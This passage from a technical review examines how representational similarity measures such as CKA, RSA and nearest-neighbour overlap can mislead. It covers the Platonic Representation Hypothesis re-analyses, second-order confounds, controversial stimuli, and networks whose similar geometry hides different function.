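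Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which made 204 pairs. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of stimuli to eight times that number. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's ability and the best layer pair's score, before and after the permutation procedure.

| Measure | Correlation with language ability, raw | After calibration |
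|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement of items. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the similarity between models apparently extends to which items are neighbours but not to how close those neighbours are.

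A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one, and 12 language models from three families are too few to tell whether the remaining trend is real. The re-analysis also weakens Huh and colleagues' original claim less than it may seem to, because they based it on nearest neighbours rather than CKA, and the nearest-neighbour result held up.

Nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the collection searched, which a permutation test would not reveal. *Back into Plato's Cave* kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 in the original collection and 0.008 among 15 million items. The lower figure is still about 12,000 times the chance level and would pass any significance test, even though the two models shared fewer than 1%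 of their neighbours. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models remained much more similar when the collection grew in the same way.

The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew when the comparison always covered the nearest 1% of items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* therefore argues that Gröger and colleagues' "local" agreement is agreement about broad categories. Similarly, among a million items, the trend with language ability vanished for ten neighbours and returned for the nearest 1%.

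It is less clear where vision and language models still disagree. Using ImageNet photographs with detailed captions, *Back into Plato's Cave* places the disagreement mainly in the fine arrangement within categories. Agreement between vision and language models was highest (0.75) when the analysis kept only the three strongest components of each representation, and fell to 0.55 when it included them all. But within single categories, agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, and for category averages it was about 84%. If the models disagreed mainly about fine detail, one would expect a larger gap between the within-category and category-average figures.

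*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to Gröger and colleagues' conclusion for another reason. Nearest-neighbour comparison is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, the number of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n stimuli with the smallest total length.

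With the same 204 model pairs and the same calibration, every pair shared significantly more links than chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then required the lengths of shared links to agree as well. They weighted each shared link by

w = exp( −|log(length in A / length in B)| / t )

after putting the two models' distances on the same scale. If the lengths differ by 10%, w is 0.91 for t = 1, 0.39 for t = 0.1 and almost 0 for t = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score was left.

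| Strictness | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The weights can only lower scores, so a fall was inevitable. The rise in scores with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

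The conclusion about distances seems better founded than the one about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. Two stimuli share a link if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. This overlap may largely explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

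In its idealised mathematical form, the hypothesis predicts that models will converge on a common table of similarities. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that this implies the distance between any two items will be the same in every model. High nearest-neighbour overlap is therefore compatible with the hypothesis but tests only part of it.

*Back into Plato's Cave* added recent language models to the original set, for a total of 55, and tested whether the trend line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with a vision model. For benchmarks of next-word prediction and everyday language understanding, the line accounted for 49% and 30% of the variation, respectively. For benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, it predicted worse than using the newer models' average overlap for every model. The overlap had levelled off while the models' scores on those benchmarks kept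 rising.

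## Different features that produce the same similarity matrix

A permutation test can show that two similarity matrices agree more closely than expected by chance, but it can't show that the two systems respond to the same feature of the stimuli. Dujmović and colleagues imagine one system that responds only to how glossy an object is and another that responds only to its shape. If the stimuli are light bulbs, balloons and dogs, both systems will place the bulbs close to the balloons and far from the dogs, so their matrices will match.

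Gloss and shape are then a second-order confound, meaning that they are different features whose similarity matrices happen to agree on the chosen stimuli. Some invented ratings show how much this agreement depends on the choice of stimuli.

| Object | Gloss | Roundness |
|---|---|---|
| light bulb | 9 | 8 |
| balloon | 8 | 9 |
| dog | 2 | 2 |
| wicker chair | 1 | 1 |
| china dog | 8 | 1 |
| tennis ball | 1 | 9 |

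Among the first four objects, differences in gloss and differences in roundness correlate at 0.96. Replacing the balloon and the chair with the china dog and the tennis ball lowers the correlation to −0.48, even though neither system has changed.

Second-order confounds arise more easily than one might expect because only the distances have to agree. If the roundness scale were reversed, so that glossy objects were the least round, every distance would stay the same and the first four objects would still give 0.96.

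### Two formulas and two sets of points

Dujmović and colleagues began with two systems simple enough to write down. Each stimulus is a point with two coordinates, and each system has its own formula for the similarity of points x and y:

System 1: exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² )

System 2: x · y / ( ‖x‖ ‖y‖ )

In System 1, the similarity between two points depends only on how far apart they are, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. System 2 uses only the angle between the points, as seen from the origin.

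The first dataset represents birds and bicycles, with 50 points scattered around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). Points in the same cluster are close together and lie in nearly the same direction. The cluster centres are 9.9 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.25. Both formulas therefore give high similarity within clusters and low similarity between them, so the two matrices correlate strongly.

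The second dataset stands for dogs and aeroplanes, with clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are again 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine is 1. System 1 still separates the clusters but System 2 doesn't, and the correlation between the matrices is low.

Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a mimic effect and the change from one dataset to the other a modulation effect. The match is not very surprising here, because with two tight clusters, a similarity matrix contains little more than the contrast between them. Any two formulas that separate the clusters will therefore produce similar matrices.

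### Networks that rely on a single pixel

The next experiment used real networks and ten categories. Dujmović and colleagues fine-tuned the image classifier VGG-16 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the median correlation distance between each pair of classes in its last convolutional layer, which gave 45 distances. Then they searched for ten positions in the picture, one per class, whose distances from one another matched the 45 class distances. They tried random arrangements, kept any whose distances had a rank correlation above 0.70 with the network's, and adjusted those until the correlation passed 0.90.

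The researchers added one pixel to every photograph at the position for its class and trained new networks on the altered photographs. These networks classified them perfectly, but their accuracy dropped almost to chance without the pixel. The ordinary network did equally well with and without it. For comparison, they also trained networks with pixel positions whose distances were unrelated to the 45 distances or negatively correlated with them.

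| Distances between pixel positions | Similarity to the ordinary network, pixel present | Pixel absent |
|---|---|---|
| Match the ordinary network's distances | Near the highest possible | Low |
| Unrelated to them | Much lower | Low |
| Negatively correlated with them | Much lower | Low |

With matching pixel positions, the similarity was about as high as between two networks that had both learned from ordinary photographs. The score drops for the other pixel positions, even though they are just as useful for classification. Dujmović and colleagues argue that this drop wouldn't be explained if the networks had similar representations and differed only in the final classifier.

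The comparison favoured the pixel networks in its choice of photographs. Photographs within a CIFAR-10 class vary a great deal, so the researchers used the five from each class whose activations were closest to the class average. The pixel positions can imitate only the differences between classes, and this selection emphasises those over the differences between individual photographs.

The third experiment replaced the ordinary network with data from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys had seen 3,200 pictures in eight categories, including faces, boats and fruit. This was too few pictures for a network to learn from one pixel, so the researchers used a white patch of five by five pixels. They also started the patch networks from random weights, so that features from earlier training on photographs could not explain a match. When the distances between patches mirrored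 those in the monkeys' brains, the patch network matched the brain data as well as an ordinary network did. It did significantly worse with the other two arrangements.

This result is a little weaker than it sounds. The patch network equalled the ordinary network's score, but that doesn't mean it reached the noise ceiling. The monkeys had also seen the original pictures, without patches. The experiment shows that a network can match a brain's similarity matrix by using a feature that played no part in the brain's responses, but it doesn't demonstrate a confound in pictures that both systems saw.

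### Categories within categories

The fourth experiment partly answers the objection that these confounds are too contrived to matter, since nobody arranges the features of ordinary photographs to match a brain's similarity matrix. Dujmović and colleagues used 910 pictures of human and animal faces and bodies, and of natural and artificial objects. They tested the networks on the 92 pictures from the well-known comparison of humans and monkeys. This time they placed the pixels by hand, without using the brain data. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate objects were near the top of the picture and those for animate ones were near the bottom, with humans on the left, animals on the right, and faces close to other faces.

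Averaged over five such arrangements, the pixel networks matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Networks with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. A feature therefore only has to follow the hierarchy of categories to produce such a match, and many natural features probably do. For example, photographs of dogs are more like photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture.

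Adding categories doesn't solve the problem, because it makes accidental matches less likely but doesn't remove agreement that comes from the hierarchy. With ten classes, the search for pixel positions had 20 coordinates to fit 45 distances. With 100 classes, it would have 200 coordinates to fit 4,950 distances, and most geometries would be impossible to imitate. But suppose two features both have larger distances between an animate and an inanimate category than between two categories of the same kind. Suppose also that this difference is twice the standard deviation of all other variation in the distances, and that the other variation is independent for the two features. If half the categories are animate, the two sets of distances will correlate at about 0.50, whether there are ten categories or a thousand.

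A researcher can check for this by computing the correlation separately within each branch of the hierarchy, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did when they compared humans and monkeys. They still found a correlation among animate objects, but not among human faces.

Cross-validation, which means fitting an analysis on some stimuli and testing it on others, doesn't help if the confound is present throughout the dataset. If glossy objects are round in both halves of the photographs, a conclusion that confuses gloss with shape in the first half will also appear to hold in the second. Researchers can counterbalance features, for example by using equal numbers of glossy and matt objects of each shape, or regress out a feature's similarity matrix. Both methods work only for features the researchers have thought of, and the possible features in photographs are practically endless.

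Dujmović and colleagues also recommend combining several similarity measures. This is sensible for other reasons but seems to help little with this problem. In the pixel experiment, for example, a linear readout could recover the class from both networks, so a readout-based measure would probably also have given them a high similarity score.

### Whether real datasets have the problem

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that none of the four experiments shows that a second-order confound produced any published result. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that such confounds likely exist in the datasets researchers use, and that removing them will require experiments with manipulated images. The argument from hierarchy makes it plausible that these confounds exist,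 but it doesn't show how much they affect any particular score.

The closest thing to a real case comes from the same monkey recordings. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined Brain-Score, a benchmark meant to measure how well networks model object recognition. It ranks networks partly by how well they predict the activity of the recorded cells. The pictures showed objects on random backgrounds, so they could separate the influence of the objects from that of the backgrounds. They found that a good proportion of the networks' success came from the backgrounds.

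If the backgrounds help a network predict the cells, the network and the cells presumably both respond to backgrounds, so they do have something in common, and this is not quite a second-order confound. The result undermines the name researchers gave to what the network and the cells share. The score came from a fitted prediction rather than from similarity matrices, so choosing a different kind of comparison doesn't avoid the problem.

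### Faces designed to make models disagree

Researchers can better answer Dujmović and colleagues by choosing stimuli on which the rival explanations make different predictions. For ordinary pictures, the predictions are often the same. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) found that networks with quite different designs predicted responses in that brain region about equally well, and suggested that the properties the networks share matter more than their differences.

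More data may not separate the models either. Researchers can test this with a model recovery simulation, in which they generate artificial data from one model and check whether their analysis identifies it among the candidates. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that, for people's similarity judgements about sets of three items, the analysis identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements. This flexible analysis adjusted each model to fit the data, which can let wrong models fit nearly as well as the right one.

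Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, made choosing the stimuli part of their method. They compared six VGG-16 networks to find out which best predicts how different two faces look to people. One had learned to name objects, two to identify people, and two to compress and reconstruct pictures of faces. The sixth had learned inverse rendering, which means using a picture to work out the settings of the graphics program that drew it.

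The stimuli came from that program, which draws a face from a list of numbers for its shape and texture. An algorithm adjusted those numbers to maximise

U = Σ p(m) f(Δₘ), where f(x) = −e^(−10x)

The sum runs over the six models, and p(m) is the prior probability that model m is the best one. To find Δₘ, the algorithm treats model m's dissimilarities as if they were human data. It measures how well a second copy of m, trained from different starting weights, predicts them, and subtracts the score of the best rival. The function f makes the algorithm concentrate on the worst cases. A lead of 0.3 over the best rival gives −0.05, a tie gives −1, and a deficit of 0.1 gives −2.7, so the algorithm gains far more from correcting a case in which the wrong model would win than from extending a comfortable lead. (The full version also allows for uncertainty about which layer to use.)

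Each stimulus set had 144 faces in 72 pairs. Participants saw six pairs at a time and arranged them on a line from "identical" to "maximally different". Thirty people judged each of three sets.

| Stimulus set | How the researchers chose the faces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from the program's range | No model beat all the others |
| Systematic | Distances from zero to the maximum, evenly spread | No model beat all the others |
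| Controversial | To make the six models disagree | Inverse rendering beat all five others |

The systematic set, which resembles one a careful experimenter might design by hand, produced very consistent judgements, and all six models came close to the noise ceiling. This is partly because each group of six pairs included one pair of identical faces and one pair as different as the rules allowed. If people put those two pairs at the ends of the line, a model that got only the ends right and ordered the other four pairs at random would still average a rank correlation of 0.71, so high scores on such a set are weak evidence for any one model.

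Golan and colleagues got the same winning network with a second controversial set. They point out that the conditions favoured this network, because it had learned to recover the numbers that the algorithm varied. Familiarity with computer-drawn faces can't be the whole explanation, since two of the losing networks had also trained on them. The researchers propose a fairer test using faces from a different program.

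Controversial stimuli exaggerate the differences between models, so a model's score on them is a poor measure of how similar it is to people on ordinary faces. Golan and colleagues recommend using these scores to compare models, not as absolute measures. The method also works only for explanations that someone has built into a model. If all six networks had shared a confound, the algorithm would not have selected for faces that exposed it.

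### Sentences on which models agree

Hosseini, Zaslavsky and colleagues tried the same approach with language in *Teasing apart the representational spaces of ANN language models* (2023) and got a different result. They took seven language models that had predicted brain activity well in earlier work and computed each model's dissimilarity matrix for 8,409 sentences of 6 to 19 words. They then repeatedly swapped sentences in and out to find a set of 200 on which the seven matrices differed as much as possible. Eight people listened to these sentences in a brain scanner.

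All seven models predicted the brain responses poorly, although Hosseini and colleagues had expected some to do better than others. The responses were about as consistent as in an older dataset on which the models did well, so noise doesn't explain the failure. The sentences also weren't unusual in any linguistic property that the researchers checked. The researchers then picked three sets of 100 sentences from the older dataset. The models predicted brain responses best for sentences on which they agreed with one another, less well for random sentences and worst for sentences on which they disagreed.

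Some of this decline is arithmetic. If k models have similarity matrices with an average correlation of r with one another, their average correlation with any brain matrix can't exceed

√( (1 + (k − 1)r) / k )

For seven models, the limit falls from 0.96 when r is 0.9 to 0.56 when r is 0.2, because models that disagree can't all be right. The limit doesn't apply exactly to Hosseini and colleagues' results, because they predicted brain responses with a regression instead of comparing matrices. It also allows one model to do very well while the rest do badly, as happened with the faces, so the more informative finding is that no model stood out.

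Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models and the brain share certain aspects of sentence representation, and that these are most apparent on the sentences where models agree. Second-order confounds are another possible explanation. On some sets of sentences, topic, vocabulary, grammar and length may all give much the same similarity matrix. Systems that respond to any of these features will then agree with each other and with the brain, even if they respond to different ones. The bulb, balloon, dog and chair are a set of this kind. Both explanations predict a closer match to the brain on the sentences where models agree, so the decline alone isn't evidence for one over the other. One could test the second by checking whether the similarity matrices of simple sentence features also match each other more closely in the high-agreement set.

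Researchers still disagree about the wider question of whether neural networks converge on universal representations. The conference CCN (2025) held a session for proponents and critics of this idea. One of its questions was whether features that networks do not share must also be absent from the brain.

### A score for two systems and one stimulus set

A similarity score depends on the stimuli as well as the two systems being compared. In the pixel experiment, the same two networks were nearly as similar as possible on one set of photographs and very different on another, though the sets differed by only one pixel per photograph. A statement such as "These networks have a similarity of 0.8" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stimuli. Dujmović and colleagues point to evidence of the same dependence in ordinary research. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found in 2021 that the match between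 image networks and the human brain varies with the pictures used.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents methods that treat the stimuli as a random sample, as researchers usually do with participants. The margin of error then accounts for how the scores would vary with other stimuli from the same population. This guards against results that depend on a few odd pictures. But if glossy things tend to be round throughout the population of photographs, new samples will contain the same confound. Only objects that have one feature without the other can expose it, such as the china dog, which is glossy but not round, and the tennis ball, which is round but not glossy.

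No stimulus set is neutral, so none gives the true score. Natural photographs contain correlations that come from the world and from photographers' habits, while controversial stimuli are rare by design. Natural stimuli are better for predicting how two systems will compare in everyday use, but stimuli that break up the natural correlations are better for finding out which features the systems respond to. A study using natural stimuli can correctly report high similarity between two systems even when a study that breaks up the correlations shows that they work differently.

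### Agreement on single items

If scores vary with the stimuli, it would be useful to know which stimuli two systems represent alike. In a 2024 follow-up, Hosseini and others sorted a fixed collection into items with high and low agreement between models. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, object that an item's classification then depends on the other items in the collection. For example, the light bulb's distances from the balloon, dog and chair are 1, 7 and 8 in gloss and 1, 6 and 7 in roundness. Its distances from the china dog, tennis ball and dog are 1, 8 and 7 in gloss but 7, 1 and 6 in roundness. The bulb would therefore count as a high-agreement item in the first set and a low-agreement item in the second.

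Saha and colleagues avoid comparing distances within a set. They first bring many models into one common space.

1. Pad the narrower models' activation tables with zeros.
2. Average the models' activation tables to get a template.
3. Rotate or reflect each model's table to fit the template, as for Procrustes distance.
4. Average the rotated tables to get a new template, and repeat until it stops changing.

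Saha and colleagues then apply the same rotations to new stimuli. Each stimulus's score is the cosine between its vectors in two models, averaged over all pairs of models. The score doesn't depend on the other test stimuli, but it still depends on the stimuli used to fit the rotations, so it is less independent of the stimulus set than they suggest.

That dependence could be useful. If a researcher fitted the gloss system to the roundness system on the bulb, balloon, dog and chair, the two would line up well. The china dog would then land above average for gloss and below average for roundness, and its low alignment score would show that it separates the two features.

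For 21 image classifiers, the common space made it possible to pick out the same photograph from 5,000 in another model's activations 64% to 87% of the time (chance is 0.02%). Correlations between models along each axis were only 0.35 to 0.53, so much of each model's activity was not shared. The item scores were highly correlated across groups of models with different architectures, sizes and training methods. Scores from untrained image networks were largely unrelated to those from trained networks, which suggests that learning determines which images models represent alike.

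Models agreed most on photographs that were typical of their category and on those that many models labelled the same way. The typicality result partly follows from how typicality is defined here, as closeness to the category's average in a space of features. Agreement was not significantly higher for photographs that people found easier to remember, name or recognise. Among sentences, the best predictor of agreement was how probable the wording was, with a partial correlation of 0.19 after controlling for other properties. The partial correlation for how easily people could picture the content was 0.14. These two small effects leave most of the variation between sentences unexplained.

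Saha and colleagues applied the method to brain scans of four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs. Item scores agreed closely among early visual areas and among later ones, but the scores of early and later areas were only weakly related. Some of the agreement between neighbouring areas may come from random fluctuations that areas share when they are scanned in the same trial, a problem that Dujmović and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work.

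The brain scores had little correlation with those of the image networks, even in the later areas that researchers usually compare with them. This seems to conflict with the idea that models agree on a stimulus because they have all converged on the brain's representation of it. But Saha and colleagues measured where people's brains agree with one another, whereas Hosseini and colleagues measured how well models predict brain responses. Both results could hold if, for example, people's brains vary in ways that none of the models do.

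## Whether similar representations do the same work

Well-chosen stimuli can show which features two layers respond to, but not how those features affect each network's output. That effect depends on the later layers, so two networks can produce identical outputs from differently arranged activations, or different outputs from activations arranged in nearly the same way.

### A code for direction

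Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's four-unit network for compass directions, used earlier to show a limit of regressing out the input, is also a simple example of how representations with different geometries can serve the same function. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. If the first unit prefers a direction φ anticlockwise from east and the others follow at intervals of 90°, the activation vectors are as follows.

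| Stimulus | General formula | φ = 0° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| east | (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| north | (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| west | (0, sin φ, cos φ, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| south | (0, 0, sin φ, cos φ) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

As φ goes from 0° to 45°, the cosine between neighbouring directions rises from 0 to 0.5, while the cosine between opposite directions stays at 0. North and west are equally far from east in the first network, but north is closer in the second. Linear CKA between the two networks on these four stimuli is 0.82.

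Both networks nevertheless encode direction exactly. To recover it, a later layer can take an arrow of length 1 in each unit's preferred direction, multiply it by the unit's activation and add up the four arrows. For east, this gives

cos φ × (cos φ, sin φ) + sin φ × (sin φ, −cos φ) = (1, 0)

whatever the value of φ. Similarity matrices ignore rotations of the activation space, but turning the preferred directions is not a rotation of that space. Because each unit cuts off at zero, turning them changes how many units respond to a given stimulus, and with it the distances between the activation vectors.

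The difference has no effect on tasks that treat all directions alike, such as reporting which way an arrow points. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a suitably adjusted readout does such tasks equally well at any φ, even under the usual models of noise in neurons.

A task can also break the symmetry. Suppose the next layer must distinguish the east–west line from the north–south line with one weighted sum. At φ = 0°, it can add the first and third units and subtract the other two. At 45°, no weights will work, because the vectors for east and west add up to (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71), and so do the vectors for north and south. For this task, the gap in CKA corresponds to a difference in what the next layer can do in one step.

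The size of the effect depends on how many units respond to each stimulus. If n units of the same width cover the circle, and n is a multiple of four, the cosine between stimuli 90° apart varies by at most (2/n) tan(π/n). This limit is 0.5 for 4 units, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. Narrower tuning increases the variation, and training can too. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained networks with 15 hidden units to reconstruct their input, noisy training could align the units along just four directions, and a penalty on activity could leave only four units active.

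They found the same effect with pictures. They trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character, and estimated φ for each network from its units' responses. CKA fell as the difference in φ between two networks grew, with a correlation of −0.91, whereas φ had almost no correlation with reconstruction error (0.03). Three standard vision models also had similarity matrices that depended on the starting angle of a rotated picture. This is weaker evidence of a difference that doesn't affect performance, because those models learned from mostly upright photographs, so they probably don't treat all rotations alike.

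### What a network's outputs leave undecided

A hidden layer has much more freedom than the choice of φ. In a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear function, the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. But the dot product of two hidden vectors changes from hᵢ · hⱼ to (Qhᵢ) · (Qhⱼ), and these are equal for every pair of stimuli only if Q doesn't distort the space the hidden vectors occupy. Networks A and B in the comparison of similarity measures were related in this way, since they differed only in the strength of their second unit. If the next layer in B gave that unit a quarter of the weight it has in A, the two networks would have identical outputs, even though their dissimilarity matrices had a slightly negative correlation.

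In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way a network of this kind can solve a task with the least possible error. In most of these solutions, the hidden similarity matrix can take almost any form. For a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant and still produced correct outputs.

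Two narrower groups of solutions each have their own fixed similarity matrix. One group minimizes the total size of the hidden activations and output weights, and its matrix for the hierarchy task reflected the hierarchy. The other minimizes the total size of all the weights, and its matrix mixed the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. A network from one group therefore matches a network from the other only imperfectly, even if they compute the same function.

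Braun and colleagues found that noise in the weights pushes a network towards these solutions. Good performance on new data and resistance to input noise don't, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. An error in an output weight does more damage if the activation it multiplies is large, and an error in an input weight does more damage if the output weight after it is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to the sum of the squared activations and the squared output weights. A unit with activation a and output weight 1/a contributes a² + 1/a² to this sum, which is 2 when a is 1 and about 16 when a is 4.

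This may help to explain why separately trained networks often have similar geometries, since many training methods favour small weights. Braun and colleagues suggest the same may be true of brains. If so, a match between two systems could reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared task.

They also tested a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden units that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. They altered its activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also added hidden units whose outgoing weights were zero. This change is especially relevant to matched stimulus sets, because such units can respond to anything, including the meaning of a sentence in any language, and so can make translations look alike without affecting any output.

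Braun and colleagues built these networks deliberately, so they show what is possible but give little evidence of how often ordinary training produces anything similar. The networks with extra units also lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights. Still, a similarity score from a trained language model doesn't show whether later layers use the units that produced it.

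Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give homomorphic encryption as a more extreme example of geometry separated from function. It allows computation on encrypted data, with each step producing a new encrypted result that decrypts to the right answer. Designers try to make the encrypted numbers reveal nothing about their contents, so similarities among them would not help anyone work out the computation. The technique is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason to expect simpler formats in systems that learn.

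### Features that take up little variance

A feature may hardly affect a similarity score even when a network uses it and encodes it in a simple format. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the networks reported both correctly for every list in a held-out test set.

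The last hidden layer has the same function for both features, which is to let the output layer compute each one with a weighted sum. But the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature.

Most similarity measures give more weight to features with more variance. Suppose a layer contains only two features, an easy one with variance 50 and a hard one with variance 5. Its linear CKA with a layer containing only the easy feature is 50/√(50² + 5²), or 0.995. Its linear CKA with a layer containing only the hard feature is 5/√(50² + 5²), or 0.10. A researcher who saw only the first score might conclude that the two networks compute the same things, although one of them can't do half of the other's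 task.

The trained networks showed the same effect. With ordinary representational similarity analysis, networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, Lampinen and colleagues trained each network on two features. Two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave much the same results.

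The order of learning explains only part of the imbalance, since the gap narrowed but did not close when the networks learned the hard feature first. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can check whether exactly one of two inputs is on by testing for "either but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate activations, which spreads the variance over more dimensions and makes the activations of two networks with the same function less alike. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its relevant inputs. Features present in 10% of the training data also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

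Similarity scores don't consistently over-weight simple features, which makes the bias harder to correct for. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Some small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly.

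Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature's low variance did not mean that the network used it less. They tested this by changing the activations. For each feature, they computed the difference between the typical activation vectors with the feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of it. Moving along the easy feature's direction could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every stimulus without changing any answer about the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's direction could likewise reverse only the answers about the hard feature, although extremely large changes affected both. The hard feature needed a smaller change, so the output layer was more sensitive to it.

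These differences also complicate the noise ceiling in comparisons with brains. Researchers usually treat the parts of brain responses that differ between people as noise or individual variation. Lampinen and colleagues point out that some of this may be important computation that people represent in incompatible ways. In one of their comparisons, networks trained on several easy features matched networks trained on several hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. If the match among the hard-feature networks had set the ceiling, the easy-feature networks would have reached it, although they couldn't do any of the hard tasks.

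### Similar matrices in differently organised networks

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee that the units are organised similarly either. A similarity matrix compares stimuli, which are the rows of a layer's activation table. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, recommend also comparing the units, which are the columns, to see whether they fall into groups with similar responses or vary gradually.

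They trained image networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave half of them a second training goal, which pulled together the responses of units that preferred the same digit so that the units specialised. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. The first four rows of the table compare each kind with ordinary networks, and the remaining rows give properties of the networks themselves, averaged over 20 random seeds.

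| Measurement | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of the arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Overlap between the units used for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Tendency of units preferring the same digit to connect (second convolutional layer) | 0.277 | 0.501 |

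The first three measures did not distinguish the two kinds of network, partly because of their design. A rotation can turn specialised units into mixtures of one another without changing the similarity matrix, so a measure that ignores rotation can't be expected to detect how specialised individual units are.

The last three results are more informative because they concern what the networks do and which units they use. Bertram and colleagues describe the internal architectures as fundamentally different, which seems too strong for a 3.6-point difference on blurred digits and a modest change in overlap, although the change in connections is larger. The experiment does show that networks can differ in their pathways and in their response to unusual inputs while standard similarity scores stay the same.

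A high score can also come from a small part of a system. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues compared subsets of neurons with the whole population. RSA and CKA scores were close to their maximum with only 5% of the neurons, even randomly chosen ones. A model could therefore reproduce the geometry of the whole population without showing what most of its neurons contribute.

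### Images on which networks disagree

Two networks can also represent an image in nearly the same way and still label it differently. Suppose each network has one unit for "cat" and one for "dog", and its answer is the label of the more active unit. Activations of (5.0, 4.9) in one network and (4.9, 5.0) in the other have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the first network answers "cat" and the second "dog". A similarity measure gives no special weight to differences that change the answer.

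Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to a picture designed to cause mistakes. Earlier work had proposed that such training makes networks converge on much the same representations. On ImageNet, more robust networks did have more similar activations in the next-to-last layer, by four different measures, but their predictions agreed less often.

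Klabunde and colleagues checked whether pairs of networks disagreed on the images for which their activations were dissimilar. In the most robust networks, they computed similarity separately for images with agreeing and disagreeing predictions. Activations were more similar for the images with disagreeing predictions according to CKA, Procrustes similarity and a measure based on topology. Only the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours was lower for those images, and the medians differed by less than one neighbour.

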